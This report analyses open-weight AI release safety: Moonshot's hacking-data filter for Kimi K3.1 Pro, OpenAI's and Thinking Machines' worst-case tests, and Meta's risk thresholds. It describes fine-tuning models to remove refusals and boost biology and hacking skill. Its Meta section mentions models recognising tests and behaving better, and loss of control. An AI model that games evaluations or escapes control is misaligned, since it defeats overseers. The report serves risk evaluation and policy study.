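Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company identified two causes. One was security-related text scattered through the general data used in mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and the final tuning. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

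This was a weaker kind of filtering than in *Deep Ignorance*, whose models never saw the hazardous text. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filter could not remove what K3 already knew about hacking. That knowledge makes it easier for an attacker to restore the missing skill, although retraining a model this large is expensive. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, points out that nobody yet knows how hard restoring it would be, and that Moonshot gave no independent evidence that the reduction would last.

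### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. According to Antipov, its tasks are built from real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment, and retrieve a secret string to prove that the exploit worked. It gets three attempts, with no tight limit on time or the amount of text it generates.

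| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. All four exactly fit a test with 21 tasks, the smallest number that works, though the test could also have 42 or 63. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about a third of the time. Moonshot certainly removed the data on purpose, but it is much less certain that the removal caused the whole 9.5-point drop.

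Even taken at face value, the drop is small compared with the improvement since K3. More training raised the score by 57 points, and the filter removed about a sixth of that gain. The filter also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That might matter if each failure set an attacker back a lot, but an attacker working on a copy of a program can usually try again.

K3.1 Pro scored 81% when it was given the vulnerable code and told where to look, as Antipov notes. Real attackers often lack the source code and also have to avoid detection, so the score does not mean that the model can break into four out of five programs. Still, Maier is right that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

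### Whether ordinary programming suffered

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. The published scores are consistent with that claim. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs, it scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%.

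Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse than the closed models on some other tests. On Program Bench, it scored 31.5% against 65.0% for Opus 5.5, according to the model-card results reproduced in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). No evidence links that result to the filter. These comparisons are with rival models and with K3, so they can't show how the filter affected its coding ability. To show that, Moonshot would have to publish the ordinary coding scores of the version it trained without removing the data.

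Agent Arena provides some outside evidence on general ability. It ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. It placed K3.1 Pro first among open models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. K3.1 Pro also ran commands much more reliably than K3. These results make a severe loss of everyday programming ability unlikely.

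No outside group appears to have published a measurement of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The British and American institutes could run ExploitBench on it and compare the result with July's to see how far the released model has advanced. They could not measure the effect of the filter, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version needed for that comparison.

### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro within this limit because the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

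The aim would stop Moonshot from publishing a model's weights only if the model were the best in the world at hacking, so a developer in second place could publish anything. It does not define a level of ability that is too dangerous for open release, so the permitted level rises whenever a closed developer launches a stronger model. The rise can be fast, as K3.1 Pro solved more than twice the share of the exploit tasks that K3 had solved three months earlier and still complied with the aim.

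The comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. In the July test of K3, the institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Anyone running an equally capable open model faces no such safeguards, so releasing one can give attackers an ability they couldn't use before, even if a closed model has had it for months.

Existing open models are a better baseline for marginal risk, and Moonshot's filter looks more useful by that comparison. By the company's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro but lower than the unfiltered version, so without the filter Moonshot would have published a stronger hacking model than DeepSeek's. The differences may be only one task each way, but they suggest that K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download.

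The model's size also limits who can run it themselves. At ordinary precision the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and a heavily compressed copy still needs about 1.4 terabytes. Most people will have to use a hosting company, which could watch for attacks, but a well-funded criminal group or a government could run its own copy.

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, for example by letting an organisation check software that nobody has audited for years. It also thinks such abilities should spread gradually. The argument about defenders is good, but it also applies to the removed skills. A team deciding which of a hundred flaws to fix first may want a model that can show which are exploitable. Filtering makes the model somewhat less useful for that work.

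Moonshot would find the aim harder to follow if it had the strongest model and had to choose between giving up a record and keeping the weights private. A company that expects to stay a few months behind its American rivals gives up almost nothing by announcing such an aim. Moonshot also worded it as an aim, not a promise, so it would lose less by abandoning it.

The work behind the filter is more informative. Moonshot traced the source of the hacking skill, removed material at two stages and trained a comparison version, which took staff time and computing power. It then published a result that made its precaution look modest. A company that wanted only a reassuring headline could have announced the removal without the numbers. But the 90.5% figure also advertises what Moonshot can build. The filter is moderate evidence of safety effort, weakened by the plausibility of other motives.

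### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, eight days before the announcement, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 concern AI and that the public could comment until 15 November. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry cited the danger of attacks on infrastructure and defence systems.

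Moonshot almost certainly began this work before the draft came out, because eight days is very little time to filter the data for two stages of training and retrain a model of this size. As a Chinese company about to publish a model that writes exploits, it had an obvious reason to pay attention to the draft. It may have had advance warning, though there is no public evidence of that.

The size of the cut also fits poorly with a legal motive. The reported controls cover kinds of technology, whereas Moonshot measured its model against the best closed systems. Removing data would be an odd way to comply with a restriction on vulnerability discovery if the model still solves 81% of exploit tasks. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) mentions possible restrictions on any model with two trillion or more parameters, a detail missing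 from Xinhua's account. If that is correct, the restrictions would cover K3.1 Pro whatever data Moonshot removed.

It is unclear how the draft would treat open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not access through an API. That would favour hosted models. But the draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open source. Weights published before the rules take effect would presumably qualify, which gives developers a reason to publish sooner. It is less clear whether a company could exempt a new model by putting it online.

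If Moonshot acted because of the draft rules, it will probably stop filtering if the final rules leave out hacking, or remove much more data if they include it. Continuing to filter when the rules don't require it would suggest that Moonshot has its own reasons for doing so.

### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

Officials can influence a company without passing a rule. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, published in August, that Beijing could stop open releases whenever it wanted and had evidently decided that K3 was an acceptable risk. China gains a lot from open releases, which put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, attract investors and staff to its start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit developers that don't have enough chips to serve every customer themselves.

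Webster does not think Beijing has settled on open weights. Some observers concluded that it had after President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in a July speech, but the same speech called for security and control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. Cyber-attacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. The October draft supports that guess, although its exemption for open source suggests that Beijing still wants the releases to continue.

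The United States was also putting pressure on Moonshot. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and the sandbox escape followed in August. Moonshot therefore had a reason to look responsible, whatever its staff believed.

None of this shows that an official asked for the filter. Other Chinese developers answer to the same government, and DeepSeek's open model scored higher on hacking, which is evidence against a general instruction from Beijing. If several Chinese companies reported similar cuts at about the same time, official pressure would become the better explanation.

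### Twelve days of hosted access

Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about twelve days before anyone could download it. During that time, Moonshot faced no competition from companies hosting their own copies, and it also offered a faster version of the model. Launch periods can be valuable, as demand for K3 surged within 48 hours when it came out, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026).

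The delay could also have had practical uses. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced software support for running the model on its chips, which takes time to develop. Moonshot could also have used the delay to watch how customers misused the hosted version. But it announced the deadline on the first day and did not make the release depend on any test result.

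The most useful comparison is K3, whose weights Moonshot published about ten days after promoting it in Shanghai, without announcing any reduction in the model's hacking ability. The wait for K3.1 Pro was about the same, although that model was far better at writing exploits. This looks like the company's normal launch schedule, and a developer with no interest in safety would have had the same commercial reason to follow it. The delay is therefore almost no evidence of Moonshot's safety effort. It would be stronger evidence if Moonshot waited longer for riskier models, or published what it had found during the wait.

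A commercial motive for the filter itself would be easier to detect. Moonshot could sell a better hacking model through its API while giving away a weaker one, as Mistral does with the voice cloning it left out of Voxtral's weights. Outsiders can now check for this by running the same exploit tasks on the hosted and downloadable versions of K3.1 Pro. If the hosted model did clearly better, the filter would look more like a way to protect sales.

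## gpt-oss and Inkling: delay and worst-case testing before release

Unlike Moonshot, OpenAI tied its release date to safety tests for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in the summer of 2025. A few days before the planned launch, the company withdrew the date and said it needed more time for the tests. It published the weights about three weeks late, together with a study of how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

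This kind of study is called worst-case testing. The developer trains the model as an attacker might, to stop refusing and, in the more thorough versions, to get better at dangerous tasks, and then measures the result. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, did a more limited study of its Inkling models in 2026.

### Two postponements

Sam Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, according to ActuIA. The company first aimed for June, but that month Altman postponed the launch, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted in July that Altman had never explained the phrase.

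On 11 July Altman again postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week. OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and Altman did not know how long that would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it later. OpenAI released the weights in two sizes on 5 August, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

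OpenAI's June explanation for the delay was consistent with anything from a research result to a marketing plan. The July explanation was more informative because OpenAI named work that it would later be expected to show it had done.

### What OpenAI tested

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these refusal rates don't apply to the model a determined attacker would use, because the attacker will remove the refusals first. In their study for OpenAI, they examined whether gpt-oss would give people dangerous abilities that existing models lacked, and how much an attacker could increase those abilities with further training.

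The imagined attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking.

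OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had found that the ordinary gpt-oss was below High in all three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for self-improvement because they thought the model was too far from High for extra training to matter.

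OpenAI's researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss model with o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below High, and with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
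| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

On the long-answer test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning the model scored above the estimated level of human experts, so the released version was the wrong one to measure. On debugging laboratory protocols, the model stayed below the experts even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

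Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available but would not substantially advance them. The table supports this conclusion. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was the strongest open model overall, but OpenAI had not fine-tuned the others or given them the same tools, so an attacker might have been able to improve them too.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been only just below High, though. It matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, so it was not far behind ChatGPT Agent, a newer product that OpenAI had been treating as High in biology since July 2025.

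The hacking results gave less cause for concern. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden string. Its improvement on professional-level challenges held back from training was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also built five simulated networks that an attacker must work through step by step. No model, including o3, got through any of them without hints.

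Most of the failures came from mistakes that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but they would probably alert the owner of a live system.

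These were weaknesses of AI agents in general in 2025, and developers have since greatly reduced them. The results of worst-case testing therefore go out of date quickly. OpenAI measured what an attacker could do with the methods of that summer, but the weights will still be available to attackers with better methods. In practice, few attackers would choose gpt-oss, because they could start from a stronger open model.

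OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology by reusing an earlier model's filter for hazardous material and roughly halving the text drawn from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no visible effect. This result is less surprising given that a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the relevant text.

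### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with the researchers. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations. In response, OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols, created a new test from material not available online, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger tools around the model.

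OpenAI's model card describes three recommendations labelled high urgency that the company did not adopt. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them, because a company concerned only with appearances could have listed just the changes it made.

The review was narrow. METR (2025), which contributed 17 of the recommendations, explains that OpenAI would consider only suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests and could be carried out within 14 business days. Suggestions that needed more time were out of scope, however important they were. The reviewers were also not asked to decide whether the model should be released. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High.

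### What happened during the July delay

The test dates allow a rough check on Altman's explanation. SecureBio finished its tests before Moonshot released Kimi K2, which came out in the same week as the postponement, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI therefore had a nearly finished gpt-oss, and had already run part of the worst-case study on it, by about when Altman asked for more time.

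This weakens one cynical explanation for the delay, that OpenAI saw how good Kimi K2 was and decided to rebuild its own model, since the version in the study had similar abilities to the one OpenAI released. But it also means OpenAI did not need the delay to start worst-case testing.

Some safety work did take place after the postponement. The study's other biology tests include Kimi K2, which OpenAI could hardly have tested before Kimi K2 was released. The 14-day limit on the reviewers' suggestions would also fit inside the 25 days between the postponement and the launch, although the review may have begun earlier. All this is consistent with Altman's explanation. It is unknown whether the extra tests changed the model or could have stopped its release. OpenAI had set its High threshold in advance, but Wallace and colleagues describe their results as only one input to the release decision.

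The delay cost OpenAI little money, so it is fairly weak as a costly signal. gpt-oss was free and performed about as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI sold, so delaying it three more weeks may even have protected some sales. OpenAI did lose attention to Kimi K2 and disappointed developers a second time.

The study is better evidence because it took specialist staff and a lot of computing, and because a bad result would have left OpenAI with written proof that its model was dangerous, a risk that a careless company would avoid. That risk was smaller than it looks, because OpenAI didn't publish the study until the day of the release and could have cancelled the launch and kept the findings private if the model had failed. Outsiders mostly see the worst-case studies that ended in a release, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it would be if the developer had promised beforehand to publish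 whatever it found.

### Inkling: a similar test with fewer numbers

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and suggests that Thinking Machines may also decide model by model whether to release weights.

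The company held back a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing it (Willison, 2026), and released it on 30 July. It deserved its own tests because it is much easier to run. A compressed copy fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip, while Inkling needs at least four.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published the day after that release, describes how the company tested both models. Its internal tests covered weapons and hacking, everyday misuse, and harmful text, image and audio prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI examined help with weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found that Inkling added meaningfully to the risk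 from existing open models.

To test the worst case, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. These versions did no better than comparable open models, and the company concluded that releasing the weights was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of models people could already download.

In this study, Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals, but not then trying to make them better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did. The omission may not matter much for hacking, where OpenAI's extra training achieved little. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to removing refusals and training with a web browser, so a test without the browser training could miss part of what an attacker might gain.

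Thinking Machines also published much less. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) contains scores for how well the model refuses harmful requests, but none for what it can do once the refusals are removed. The safety section of its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is almost word for word the same. Willison found Inkling's card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Anyone can repeat the fine-tuning on the public weights, but without published scores they have nothing to compare their results with.

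The conclusion is still plausible. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM-5.2, which people could already download, scored 82.7%. Someone who wanted help with hacking would have had little reason to choose Inkling. Coding scores are weaker evidence about biology, where outsiders have to rely on the company and the testers it chose.

The two companies also judged their models against different standards. OpenAI used both a fixed threshold and a comparison with existing open models. Thinking Machines' published conclusion rests on the comparison with existing open models, which had become far more capable in the intervening year. Wallace and colleagues had warned that such a comparison can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Thinking Machines accepts that a model can be unsafe without advancing the frontier, and it considered whether Inkling would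 make existing dangers easier to exploit. But it did not name a level of danger at which it would withhold a model that was no more dangerous than its rivals.

### Stages for stronger models

Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It proposes widening access step by step, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2, but the first steps would be hosted. A limited group would first use the model through an API, and the public would then get monitored access. Thinking Machines would publish the weights last, if at all.

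Trusted users would get extra access along the way. Security teams could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had it, and could fine-tune it on the company's servers to build defences. Vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. At each step the company would choose the most open option the evidence supported, and a model it held back could become safe to publish once defences improved.

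This is a sensible use of the time before release because, unlike an ordinary delay, it lets the people who have to defend against the model prepare. It works only if they do prepare, and a hospital that takes a year to install a security update will gain little from three weeks' notice.

Thinking Machines would also profit from the hosted stages. Its main product is Tinker, a paid service for fine-tuning models, and the proposal presents services like Tinker as a stage between an ordinary API and open weights. Hosting gives the company more control over misuse, but a company that cared only about revenue would also want customers to spend longer on Tinker before they could download the model.

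Published criteria for moving between stages would help separate the two motives, but Thinking Machines has not supplied them. It left open what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would make it pause, and how it would measure whether society was ready. It promised a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions, but this does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It kept another promise from the same post within a month by offering safety researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

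Thinking Machines first used the staged approach on 5 November, for a model with 594 billion parameters. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) cites the July post as the basis for the approach. The company offered the model only through Tinker and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Artificial Analysis calculated in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that the release would make the model the highest-scoring open model from outside China, so the company had an incentive to publish quickly.

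Tying the release to the end of outside testing is better than tying it to a date alone. But the testers were still working when the company announced the release week, which suggests that the company expected no serious problem and had left little time to fix one. A week is also too short for defenders to do much with early access. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already beat the new model on several coding tests, so the short wait may have been reasonable. Without published criteria, nobody outside the company can tell whether it would wait longer before releasing a more dangerous model.

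### Telling a safety delay from other delays

Developers postpone releases for many reasons, and citing safety in an announcement does not prove that it was the reason for the delay. Two Llama models that Meta held back are useful comparisons.

| Delay | Reason stated or reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 34B, July 2023 | Too little time for safety testing | A coding model built from it five weeks later |
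| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Disappointing performance | Apparently no release |
| gpt-oss, June 2025 | An unexplained surprise | A second postponement |
| gpt-oss, July 2025 | More safety tests | Weights and a detailed study after 25 days |
| Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Unfinished tests | Weights and brief conclusions after 15 days |

Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes but held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters. It explained in its paper that it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently (attack it to find its weaknesses). Admitting this was mildly embarrassing, and a careless company could have released the model anyway or left it out of the paper. But Meta gave up little by withholding it, because users could choose a smaller or larger version of Llama 2.

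Meta called this a delay, but it apparently never published the 34B chat model. In August 2023 it released Code Llama, a family of programming models, one of which was built by further training the withheld 34B weights. Much of what the withheld model had learned was therefore public within weeks. Meta may have found a safety problem in the chat version, or it may have lost interest once newer models were on the way. These explanations would imply very different things about its safety effort, and no public test result shows which is right.

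Meta delayed Behemoth for technical reasons. It previewed the model in April 2025 as the largest of the Llama 4 family, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May that the company had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta does not appear to have blamed safety, though a need for more testing might have sounded better than disappointing performance.

Developers sometimes compete for attention by announcing a model before they release its weights. Announcing early lets a developer claim a place in the rankings while it finishes its work. On 17 October 2026 Lambert wrote that Mistral had announced Large 4, and the American start-up Reflection had announced its first model, Beam, before either company had released its weights. Meta then published the weights of a stronger model ahead of both. Mistral published its weights later that month, and nothing about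 the wait suggests that safety caused it.

To tell which kind of delay a developer is having, an outsider should first check whether it named the unfinished tests when the delay began, because a reason given months later is much easier to invent. The outsider should then look for a dated account of the tests that includes which version of the model the developer used. The dates in OpenAI's study made it possible to check Altman's explanation, although they show that part of the work came before the delay. Comparing the tested and released versions would also show whether the developer had fixed anything or had spent the time improving benchmark scores.

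The length of the delay is much less useful as evidence of safety effort. Behemoth had the longest delay in the table, for reasons unrelated to safety, and a team that starts its tests early may need no delay. If OpenAI had finished its study in June and launched on time, the public would have seen no sacrifice, even though OpenAI would have deserved more credit for planning.

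## Meta's risk thresholds, from the Frontier AI Framework to Muse Spark Open

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against a risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer promises to act differently. Meta published its first thresholds in February 2025, while it was still publishing the weights of its best language models. It rewrote them in April 2026, a day before launching a model whose weights it kept private. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, from the same family, and said the model met its thresholds for release.

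Meta had agreed to write such a document in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, but Meta met the deadline a week early.

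### The February 2025 framework

Meta (2025) organised its *Frontier AI Framework* around catastrophes it wanted to prevent. Meta would assess whether a model could help someone carry out one of a short list of attacks. Extensive chemistry knowledge alone would not put a model over a threshold.

Three entries on the list concerned hacking: breaking into a well-defended company network automatically from start to finish, exploiting unknown flaws in popular software before anyone could fix them, and running scams that do widespread economic damage. Three more concerned chemical and biological weapons: unskilled people obtaining known weapons of medium impact, skilled people obtaining high-impact biological weapons, and well-resourced groups developing new ones. For each entry, Meta wrote at least one "threat scenario" describing what an attacker would do with the model's help.

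Meta then defined three levels of risk. They depend on "uplift", the extra help that someone gets from the model.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Table entry | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It gives no "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | "Release" | Choose safeguards to suit the release |
| High | It gives "significant uplift" but does not enable any scenario | "Do not release" | Limit access to a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate |
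| Critical | It "would uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Stop development" | Limit access to a few experts and look for mitigations |

Meta would almost never have had to keep its promise to "stop development". A model was "uniquely enabling" only if the threat scenario would not happen without that particular model. If an attacker could do the same thing with a rival's model, neither model met the definition. Meta could have built a very dangerous model without reaching the critical level, as long as another company had built one like it first. Moonshot's aim of staying behind the frontier has the same weakness.

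The high level did not cover this case either, because Meta limited it to models that do not enable any threat scenario. A model that enabled an attack, but was not the only one that could, fitted neither definition. This is a bad gap in a document about catastrophes, although Meta presumably did not intend it and would surely have put such a model in one of the upper levels.

Meta also gave itself a way to lower a model's rating from critical to high. If a model seemed to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, which could bring the rating down to high. This makes some sense, since an attacker who can design a virus may still be unable to grow it. But Meta would have been changing its threshold after finding that a model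 had crossed it.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta renamed the framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in version 2, dated 7 April 2026. The company called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). A comparison with the 2025 text mostly supports that description, but the actions tied to the upper levels became weaker.

| Provision | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
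|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" an attack? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? | Tighter |
| Critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| High level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Somewhat looser |
| Lowest level | "Release" | "Deploy" | None |
| Areas covered | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
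| Trigger for harder hacking tests | No figure | 75% success within ten tries | Tighter |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | No figure | 80%, and 40% under attack | Tighter, but still lenient |
| Attackers considered for open weights | People who add tools to the model | Also people who retrain it | Tighter |

The new main test is the most valuable change. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if other models would have served the attacker equally well. A Meta model could meet this test. Meta's change log says the new wording replaces "uniquely enable" at both upper levels. This slightly overstates the change, because the old high level already depended on "significant uplift" and part of the critical level still uses "uniquely enable".

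Meta also made a less obvious improvement to its baseline. In 2025 it counted a catastrophe only if nobody could already cause it with "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. Version 2 compares the model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, which accounts for risk that builds up over a series of releases. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the comparison group may use existing AI models. If Meta relies on those studies, it will still be measuring risk against a baseline that rises as existing models improve.

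The new entry for the high level is less of a reversal than its wording suggests. The 2025 text also called for Meta to reduce a high-risk model to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release it. But that text stated flatly that Meta would not release a high-risk model externally, so readers in 2025 could fairly have expected a high rating to keep a model inside the company for some time, which readers of version 2 would not expect.

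Meta loosened the critical level more. It now applies that level when continued development could contribute to an attack, or when releasing the model could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Development may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the table does not define. The explanatory text is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it does not attach to the high level.

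Version 2 also drops the procedure that allowed a model to be moved out of the critical level by adding new scenarios. It covers more models, too. The 2025 text defined frontier AI in one place as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and in another as models that exceed them. Under the narrower definition, a company in second place would have had nothing to assess. Version 2 covers any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's earlier models, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations.

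Meta removed one commitment unrelated to danger. In 2025 it wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". Version 2 does not repeat this intention, though it mentions sharing weights as a benefit of openness.

The revision makes Meta act sooner but lets it do less when it acts. That is probably a good trade, because a promise to stop everything doesn't constrain a company if the condition for stopping can hardly ever occur. By contrast, Meta's first model under the new rules reached the high level before safeguards were applied.

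### The new tests and their pass marks

In 2025 Meta said the science was too weak for definitive numerical measures of uplift. Version 2 includes numbers, though Meta calls several illustrative and reserves the right to change them.

Meta first tests a model's hacking ability on simple capture-the-flag challenges, each with a single target and few defences. It measures pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and will not deploy the model before running harder tests.

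A model does not have to be reliable to reach 75%. If its chance of solving a challenge on one attempt is 13%, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75

That makes it a sensitive trigger, as a first screening test should be. The threshold for a final high rating is much higher. Meta's examples are breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, and producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software.

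For biology, Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of hazardous requests from SecureBio. A model that needs safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against known jailbreaks. These minimums are low, because a model that only just met them would give unsafe answers to one in five plain requests and three in five jailbreak attempts. If two jailbreak attempts were independent, at least one would work 84% of the time. Meta says it may require higher rates for more capable models.

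The new area, loss of control, covers situations in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that power. Meta looks for failures in two safeguards, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, that protect against many of the disasters that might follow. It does not try to list the disasters themselves. Testing could fail because AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can check them, or because a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

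Meta examines a model more closely under this heading if, for example, it consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta then measures the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The illustrative thresholds are at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of how often it takes harmful actions when working as an agent.

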